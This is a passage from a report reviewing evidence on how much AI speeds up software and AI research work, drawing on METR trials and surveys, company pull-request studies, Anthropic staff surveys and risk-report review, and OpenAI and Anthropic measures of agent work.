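METR lists several alternatives, the most direct of which is to pay developers more and run shorter, more intensive trials, so that the developers stick to the rules. This is affordable for a few dozen developers, since the first trial covered about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 at the hourly rate. But a short trial would miss any gains that take months of practice to appear.

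METR could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to give up AI for everything. The trial would also need many more developers to detect the same effect, because some developers are much faster than others.

A third option is to give everyone the same tasks. This stops participants from withholding the best ones, but the researchers have to choose tasks that represent real work, and participants will know less about them than about their own projects. Two small comparisons from 2026 show how much the choice matters.

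Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, asked people to rerun the code behind 20 published papers in machine learning and social science and reproduce the results, randomly assigning them to work with or without an agent. The agent more than halved the time this took. The real speedup was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person finished, while everyone with an agent finished in time. Reproducing results is closer to AI research than maintaining a web browser is, but agents are also very good at it. The best agent working alone scored 100% on a benchmark of similar tasks.

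*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers* (2026) reports the opposite result at a robotics company. On every task, the developers with an agent took at least as long as those without. On one task with a one-hour limit, both developers without an agent finished, in 38 and 42 minutes, while both with an agent ran out of time. The study had only a handful of participants and used tasks of 30 or 60 minutes, so it is weak evidence about agents in general, but it makes it harder to assume that the slowdown disappeared everywhere once better models arrived.

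Researchers can also study records of normal work instead of running a trial. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long a skilled engineer would have taken to produce the successful results without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time its staff spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

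METR treats these ratios as rough upper limits. The transcripts leave out work done without AI and include tasks people would have skipped without it. In one sample of eight tasks, those that would have been skipped made up about 47% of the estimated time. The model's time estimates were also usually higher than the staff's, and METR had only 34 human estimates to check them against. The person with the highest ratio ran an average of more than two agents at once. This suggests another weakness in METR's earlier trials, which compared tasks one at a time and could miss the benefit of doing several together.

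The other proposals are surveys and tests of agents working alone, which avoid the problem of withheld tasks but lose the direct comparison. Combining better pay with tasks large enough for several agents looks like the most promising fix, since it addresses both of the follow-up's main failures. It would still measure task speedup, not whether the tasks were worth doing.

### A company that doubled its code changes

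In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

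The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose use of AI had stayed the same.

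He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI increased output about 1.5-fold at April 2026 usage levels. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first started using AI and grew from there. In a separate month-by-month analysis, output reached 1.5 times its old level after three months and twice its old level after nine. If this growth comes from practice, METR's first trial was too short to capture much of it. But the models were also improving over those months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models.

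The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give increases of just 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. He et al. think these methods attribute too much of the steep rise in early 2026 to a general trend. This is plausible because so many developers were using AI by then that AI may have largely caused the trend.

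Developers may also inflate their pull request counts to meet an official target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, which suggests that trivial changes did not drive the increase. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues conclude that developers were not simply gaming the target, but acknowledge that none of this shows how much the new code was worth.

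They also found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is only weak evidence that quality held up, since bad code can cause trouble for years without anyone reversing it. Meanwhile, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

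Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This difference fits METR's explanation of its first trial, although the newer projects also used more modern programming tools.

The company was an unusually favorable setting for AI, with no limits on tool spending, so He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an average. The increase was smaller at Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that engineers there who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they otherwise would have. Both tools are agents that developers run by typing commands.

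The comparison group at Microsoft already had code completion, chat and an agent inside their code editors, so the 24% measures what the new agents added. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used the output of engineers who never used the new tools to estimate what would have happened without them. They tested the method by pretending that the tools had arrived three months earlier, and correctly found no significant effect. They work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of one of the two agents.

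Engineers also merged 50% more in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 15% more in weeks when they used them on three days. These differences can't be taken as the effect of using AI more, because people may use agents most in weeks when they have a lot of easy code to write.

### From code to finished software

A merged pull request is still only a step toward software that someone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. Later agents edit code while the developer watches, and the newest ones take a task and work on it alone. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year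 earlier, to avoid comparing them with people who were quietly using AI. Developers who used all three kinds of tool increased their output by very different amounts at each stage:

| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3× |

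Demirer and colleagues emphasize commits as a measure of coding activity. Commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. A company that counted lines of code could report a seventeenfold gain for developers who published only slightly more software. The table gives another reason to doubt Kwa's (2026) assumption that each new line of code is worth as much as an old one.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort. Someone has to check that the code works, fit the pieces together and decide what to publish. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by

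[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and the effort at the next stage. Demirer and colleagues find that an elasticity of 0.25 fits their data, so code is a poor substitute for the work that follows it. If the two have equal weight, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code could.

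The model overstates the bottleneck because it holds effort at the later stages fixed. A developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, and the company that He and colleagues studied used AI for much of its reviewing. The pattern in the table does not depend on the model, but its interpretation is also uncertain. A release counts once whether it contains one improvement or fifty, so developers could be publishing better software without publishing much more often. The data are also weak evidence about programs that companies build for their own use, which include most research code.

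Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, to see whether people were using the extra software. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to attract users. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

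### What carries over to AI research

AI research also involves work after the code is written, and its experiments have to wait for chips. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could lead people to spend more of their time checking whether AI has designed and run experiments correctly, much as it shifted the burden to reviewers at He's company.

Some obstacles in commercial software matter less in AI research, however. A researcher doesn't need customers to discover a new training method, and can use a rough program once and throw it away. The largest gains at He's company came in newer code, and much research code is new. The speedup on a typical coding task could therefore be larger at an AI company than in any of these studies, even if a smaller part of it reaches the final product. The elasticity of 0.25 comes from public software projects, so a model of AI research shouldn't use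 it without adjustment.

The gains will also change as AI moves into later stages. In Demirer's model, a tool that raises output near the end of the process increases the final product more than one that raises output by the same factor at the start, because the gain passes through fewer bottlenecks. For AI research, help with choosing experiments could therefore matter more than another large increase in coding speed, but a trial that timed only coding would miss it. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases outperformed human experts.

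## Surveys and staff estimates

Trials of coding tools leave out much of what AI researchers do, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The simplest way to cover the whole job is to ask people how much AI helps them. METR has surveyed technical workers in general, and Anthropic has repeatedly surveyed its own staff.

### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using AI agents for seven months.

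METR wanted to separate value from speed. For speed, it asked how much longer people's tasks would take without AI. For value, it asked about their work as a whole and counted as valuable whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. It put the value question in three ways:

- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
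- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median speedup was 3 times.

METR gives an example of how gains in speed and value can differ. An academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Work in the rest of the week goes no faster. The speedup over the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if hardly anyone needs the website. METR expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger.

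METR also used one of the value questions to ask about other years. The median respondent recalled a value uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial thought they were getting at the time, when AI was actually slowing them down. People may therefore remember their impressions well even if those impressions were wrong.

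### How far to trust the answers

The three value questions served as a check on each other. Their answers were moderately correlated, but the question about fractions gave a different uplift from the one about months, when the two should have matched. The question about copies should have given higher numbers, because several people can't divide one job perfectly, but it didn't clearly do so. Wording alone can apparently move the median by tenths of a point, even when the same people answer.

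METR gave each response points for problems such as listing working hours that added up to far more than 100%, or saying in one answer that AI helped and in another that it hurt. It removed the 10 worst of 359 responses. Only about a third had no problems, but most of the main results barely change with a stricter or looser cutoff, and the median speedup changes the most.

As another check, METR asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this broadly consistent with the claimed gains but weak evidence for them, because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. METR also used a language model to estimate the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their estimated salary.

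Selection effects are a more serious problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and people who finish a long survey about AI may be unusually interested in AI. METR's staff and their contacts responded much more often, and the staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans toward thinking that its staff were more accurate because they knew about the gap between believed and measured speedup in its first trial. The staff may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. A company could test the first explanation by telling a random half of its respondents about that trial before they answer.

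METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. METR confirmed none of the tenfold gains in value, but it did not check modest or low answers in the same way, and those could also be wrong.

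### What AI company staff have reported

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the AI Futures Project asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI assistance multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress. Their typical answer was about 1.15 for the whole company, compared with having no post-2022 AI systems. The project thought this was probably too high, because at least two respondents seemed to confuse the company's progress with researchers' own productivity.

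Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result, a gain two to three times as large as a year earlier. The comparison over time depends on memory, because the *Claude at Work Survey* asks people what share of their work involved AI 12 months ago. The answer options are five wide ranges, such as 20–40%. The survey also first asks for the respondent's name, which could discourage staff from telling their employer that its main product doesn't help them much.

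Anthropic has since published smaller surveys in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, fewer than 20 heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2 times and a mean above 3 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff, whose answers ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2 and a mean of about 2.5. The mean fell although the model had improved, probably because Anthropic had stopped concentrating on its heaviest users. The samples are also small enough for one answer to shift the mean. If the person who said 8 had said 4, the mean for Opus 4.6 would have been 0.25 lower.

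In the same month, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant a speedup of AI progress as a whole, this corresponds to a labor uplift of about 1.4 to 1.6 under Redwood Research's constants, lower than the staff's median.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack about Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes the question only as asking for the productivity uplift they experienced from the model "relative to zero AI assistance". Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4x. A geometric mean gives very high answers less influence than an ordinary mean does.

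| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 to Mar 2025 | 4 researchers at leading companies | Pace of their company's algorithmic progress | About 1.15× |
| Aug 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | Their own productivity | 1.5× |
| Nov 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users at Anthropic | Their own productivity with Opus 4.5 | Median 2×, mean over 3× |
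| Feb 2026 | 16 Anthropic technical staff | Their own productivity with Opus 4.6 | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| Mar 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Their own productivity with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | About 4× |

The rise from 1.15 to 4 in little over a year looks steeper than it was, because the first figure measures algorithmic progress and the later ones measure labor uplift. With Redwood Research's weight on labor, algorithmic progress that is 1.15 times as fast corresponds to a labor uplift of about 1.3. The respondents also changed from one survey to the next, and nobody has published repeated surveys of the same group. An increase is still believable, since reported gains also rose in METR's survey, where each person answered the same question for different years.

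More recent system cards cover what the models can do more than how much they speed up research. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, included further survey results about Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), most respondents did not expect that model to fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but they were almost evenly divided on whether it would be able to handle vague week-long tasks. In the card for Mythos 5, from June, Anthropic judged that the model was still well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research and that the model's abilities were improving at the expected rate.

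### The dispute over the fourfold figure

Anthropic wrote that it took the fourfold figure seriously and that the figure matched the company's experience of the model. Redwood Research replied that the figure was very unlikely to be true as a measure of labor uplift, and guessed about 1.55 instead, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It acknowledged that its guess was imprecise, but thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

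By Redwood Research's conversion, a labor uplift of 4 makes overall AI progress about 75% faster, while an uplift of 1.55 makes it about 18% faster. A true uplift of 4 would also mean that AI was further along than the post's author had believed, and the author would then have expected AI to take over coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

Part of the disagreement may be about what the number means. Redwood Research lists several things that employees could have had in mind:

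- how much faster everyone would have to work to make up for losing AI (labor uplift)
- how many times more staff the company would need without AI
- how much longer this week's work would take without AI
- how much of the work AI systems now do

The third usually gives a higher number than the first, because it includes work that people wouldn't have taken on if AI hadn't made it quick. An engineer on the imaginary team of ten could truthfully answer 3, although the team's labor uplift is 1.6. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff answer this way.

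A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. In METR's survey, the median speedup was 3 and the median value uplift was 1.4 to 2. If Anthropic's staff reported speed, and the same ratio holds for them, a speedup of 4 corresponds to a value uplift of 1.9 to 2.7. Staff may also be wrong about their speed. Developers in METR's first trial believed their speedup was 1.25 when it was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the value uplift by 1.5 gives 1.3 to 1.8, and Redwood Research's guess is in the middle of that range.

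Both corrections are uncertain. Anthropic's staff have had much more practice with AI than the developers in that trial, and may judge its effect more accurately. They may also have been thinking about their total output already, in which case only the second correction applies and the result is about 2.7, close to the 2.5 that Kwa later inferred from Anthropic's code. A sincere answer of fourfold is therefore compatible with a labor uplift anywhere from about 1.3 to nearly 3.

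Anthropic also found that staff tended to overrate Mythos Preview in the early weeks. Several said that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company looked into each case, it found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic points out that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff underrated.

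Much of Redwood Research's complaint was that Anthropic had not published the wording of the question, how long people spent on it, or how far the company itself believed the answer. The model was not public either, so outsiders could not try it, and the poll was almost the only direct evidence they had. Anthropic released more details in the Opus 4.7 card. It has also moved some way toward its critics. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), the company thinks the true gain is somewhat below 4.

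### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also used a staff survey for its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had passed most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that it was incapable. The company relied mainly on asking the same 16 people who had estimated their productivity gains whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher (an "L4" inside the company). This survey was about capability, but the problems METR found with it also apply to surveys about speed.

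At first, 11 people thought such a replacement unlikely even with three months of improvements to the software around the model. Three thought it likely with those improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, some of whom had given answers that were hard to reconcile, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic reported that all five had either misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and its risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

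METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they could all have answered "Unlikely", and the result would have looked reassuring. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

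The framing may also have pushed answers downward. Staff read in the first line that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that a replacement researcher would have but that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem, but it would have been easy to avoid.

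Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Even if every correction was right, this was one-sided, because someone who had ticked "Unlikely" by mistake would never have received a message. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and concluded that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

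METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review but did not, and it made no redactions.

In its next such survey, Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. This time the company published the answers without following up with respondents, and said it suspected the numbers would fall if it did. Staff thought the model was weak at managing vague week-long tasks, understanding the company's priorities and checking its own work. They could still believe that the model makes them four times as productive, because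 an assistant can speed up a job without being able to do all of it.

### Better questions and better respondents

Despite these problems, METR recommends that AI companies run more surveys. A survey costs far less than a trial, and a company can repeat it with every new model, including unreleased ones. Surveys can also cover work that is hard to time or to score automatically, and companies can use them to ask staff directly about value, while a trial normally measures only how long tasks take.

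Survey estimates have usually been higher than estimates from experiments, but it is unclear how much of this is exaggeration, because most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the models were better. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that measured both beliefs and results for the same people and work. Repeating that comparison with today's agents would show whether a correction factor like the 1.5 above is still reasonable.

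The most important improvement is to state exactly what the number means. When people are asked how much more productive AI makes them, they have to decide whether that means speed or value, and whether to consider the work they do now or the work they used to do. METR avoids this in its question about months by asking how long it would have taken without AI to produce as much value as they did last month. METR's respondents differed on which version of the question they found most natural, so asking it in more than one way is useful, but many also complained that the survey was too long.

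METR and Redwood Research disagree somewhat about whom to survey. METR favors managers and researchers who study productivity, because they are closer to deciding whether spending on AI is worthwhile and METR expects their answers to be better grounded and less biased. Redwood Research would prefer employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting, even if they don't represent the staff. It would also like an outside organization to run the surveys, ideally in the same way at every company.

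Survey results can depend on which employees are asked. Managers can see what a team delivers, but they may not know how its members spend their time, and they may have approved the spending on AI. Employees who follow AI forecasting probably already have opinions about how fast AI is progressing. A company could put the same question to managers, to these employees and to a random sample of staff, and publish the three results separately. If the results agreed, the answer would be less likely to depend on who was asked.

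METR suggests two further ways to make answers more reliable. One is to take AI tools away for a month from some randomly chosen respondents, so that the question about giving up AI has real consequences. The employer should name the price for going without the tools, since it gets most of the benefit from them. The other is to survey the same people again in March 2027, when those who forecast a value uplift of 2.5 for that month could say what they think it is. A mismatch would show that they had misjudged the trend, but a match could still come from making the same mistake twice.

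## The share of research work done by AI

Companies can also measure AI's part in research from their own records of how long agents run, what code they write and which tasks they finish. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, but calculating AI's share requires dividing by the total amount of research work. Nobody has a unit for that total, so companies count hours, tokens, lines of code or tasks instead.

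### What 3.1 agent-workdays amount to

OpenAI reported that agents logged 3.1 workdays for every human workday in August 2026. That puts the agents' share of all workdays at 76% (3.1 of every 4.1). Before June, OpenAI found, agents had logged less time than people.

AI agents could produce anywhere from a small fraction to most of the value, depending on how much an agent-workday is worth compared with a human workday. If the two were worth the same, agents would produce 76% of the value. If an agent-workday were worth half as much, they would produce 61%, and if it were worth a fiftieth, 6%.

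Hours are also an imperfect measure of how much work agents do. If a new model did the same work in half the time, agents would log 1.55 workdays per human workday and their share would fall to 61%. A researcher who sets four agents to work on the same bug and keeps the best fix raises the share, even if one agent would have been enough. A growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once.

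Even with a perfect measure of value, it would be hard to say how much of the value is due to AI, because people and agents produce it together. A team with a labor uplift of 1.6 would lose three-eighths of its effective labor if it lost its agents, but nearly all of it if it lost its people, since nobody would tell the agents what to work on. The two losses add up to far more than 100%, so there is no natural way to divide the credit.

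The number of tokens AI generates is easier to measure than the value of its work, but it is a poor guide to that value. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, but it is very unlikely that OpenAI's lawyers did 13 times as much legal work. Part of the increase came from staff moving from chatbots to agents, which write out many intermediate steps.

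Money is a somewhat better unit, because a company is unlikely to keep paying for agents that achieve nothing. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. By OpenAI's November update, the median was $2,400, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest spending at $23,000. If a researcher costs the company $3,000 a day, which is only a guess, AI's share of the combined cost of researcher and AI rose from 17% to 44% at the median. But OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and a price cut would lower the share without changing anyone's work.

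### What OpenAI's agents work on

In its September report, OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by type of work. It used a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and its list divides the work into six phases:

- deciding what to work on and where to put resources
- designing ideas and specifications
- building code and datasets
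- running training, tests and hardware
- analyzing the results
- communicating findings and decisions

In January, agents spent most of their tokens on code for research and infrastructure. By August, use had grown in every phase, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of use.

Token counts probably understate AI's share of planning. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for the project takes thousands of lines. If AI made half of these decisions, planning would still account for few tokens. OpenAI says that people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is better evidence than token counts that planning remains human work.

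The report's most direct evidence that a bottleneck has shrunk comes from technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This suggests that agents are doing work that researchers needed and that used to take two people's time. These declines don't show how much sooner the experiments finished.

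The record number of experiments in August is harder to interpret, partly because OpenAI had more chips. Another reason is that the company divides the number of experiments by the number of active experimenters. If people who run only an occasional experiment stopped running any, the average would rise even though nobody was running more.

OpenAI also estimated agents' success rates, which generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Counting every successful task in that range as the agents' work would therefore give them more than twice as many as they completed alone.

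OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows human help and sets no success rate, so a system can meet it while failing most long tasks when it works alone.

### Tasks completed without help

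The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, includes estimates of how many tasks agents complete with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by task length:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

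Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

The 46% figure covers only the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents. Researchers presumably keep many tasks that they expect an agent to fail, so AI's share of all research tasks of this length is probably lower.

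The average also depends on which tasks people delegate. If half were monitoring and half were serving code, the rates above would give an overall success rate of 52%. If monitoring rose to 80%, the same agents would have an overall rate of 68%. The average can also understate improvement, because people who trust agents more will give them harder work. A doubling in seven months is large enough that better agents are probably a major cause, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

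### An AI system as the grader

OpenAI has too many agent sessions for people to read, so it uses another AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to look for evidence of whether each task succeeded. The time a person would have needed is also an estimate. In the September analysis, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

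Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the estimated success rate. Suppose a third of tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the others. The success rate for all tasks could then be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range, since agents usually do better on tasks with a clear test of success.

Errors in the time estimates would distort the results too. The language model that METR used on its staff's transcripts usually estimated longer times than the staff did. If OpenAI's estimates have the same bias, some of the tasks it labels as two to four hours take only one, and agents look better at long tasks than they are.

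A classifier can also miss what happens outside the session. A researcher may accept an agent's analysis and find a mistake in it a week later, or may fix the agent's code by hand. In both cases, the agent could appear to have succeeded without help. And if the classifier and the agent are built on similar models, the classifier may accept the agent's mistakes as correct.

Most of these errors would affect the March and October figures similarly, so the increase is more reliable than either percentage if OpenAI used the same grader for both months. People could check the grader by scoring a random sample of sessions without seeing the grader's scores. For the hardest sessions, they would have to ask the researcher some weeks later whether the work had turned out to be sound.

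Anthropic has a similar measure with much higher numbers. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. Anthropic ranks problems by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI ranks them by how long they would take, and an open-ended problem can be a short one. The higher numbers therefore don't mean that Anthropic's agents were far better than OpenAI's.

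### Who wrote the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have also put the share at 90% or more. Anthropic says this higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged into production.

The lower figure is conservative for two more reasons. Anthropic's system for attributing lines misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not credited to Claude include files generated by ordinary software. Suppose that out of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 80, ordinary software generated 10 and people typed 10. Claude's share would be 80% of all lines but 89% of the lines written by either Claude or people.

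Anthropic's other code figure provides a rough check on the 80% share. If the typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% was 1.6 times the 2024 total. Engineers who let agents do most of their coding probably don't type that much more than before, so much of that 20% is probably unattributed or automatically generated code. Claude's share was therefore probably well above 80%.

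The share of code written by AI is becoming a less useful measure as it approaches 100%. It could be 95% both at a company where engineers design every change and agents only write the code, and at one where agents find the problem, fix it and test the fix.

### Who leads the work

Epoch AI built its task list partly to avoid measures that researchers use because they are easy to obtain. Economists who study automation usually rely on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks they involve. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 vague tasks, such as analyzing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's list has over sixty more specific tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how much of it AI has taken over.

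In September 2026, Anthropic applied the same scale to its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measures it wants AI companies to report, along with how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate compute. For August, the results were:

| Level | AI's role | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
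|---|---|---|
| 5 | Autonomous: does the task with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves | About 26% |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction | About 64% or more |
| 0 to 2 | Assists, helps marginally or isn't used | Less than 10% |

The journalist 吕 (2026) describes an example of level 4 in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. After a data pipeline fails overnight, an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation.

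According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned each kind a level of AI involvement.

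The share of work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% six months later. Part of this rise may come from the sharp line between levels. If AI did 45% of a task in February and 55% in August, its contribution grew by only ten percentage points, but the task moved from mostly done by people to mostly done by AI. If many tasks were just below the line in February, a moderate improvement could have moved a quarter of them over it. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between collaborating and leading is subjective. A chart of the average level over time would be less sensitive to where the line falls.

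Anthropic could also truthfully summarize the same data in very different ways, reporting that AI does much of the work in over 90% of its research, that AI leads 26% of it, or that AI does none of it autonomously.

When AI's share is measured from a list of tasks, the result depends on how finely the work is divided. If "write experiment code" becomes ten tasks and "choose a research direction" stays as one, AI's share goes up. Epoch AI tried to limit this effect by splitting a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It also made finer distinctions in work that requires judgment, since people disagree about how well AI can do it. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective.

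Calculating AI's share of research work also requires weighting each task, and the obvious weights differ. In a study of scientists in general, Anthropic found that data analysis accounted for 48.1% of the sessions in its coding agent and 33.7% of Claude sessions, but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis. Weighting AI research by sessions would probably give a higher AI share than weighting it by importance.

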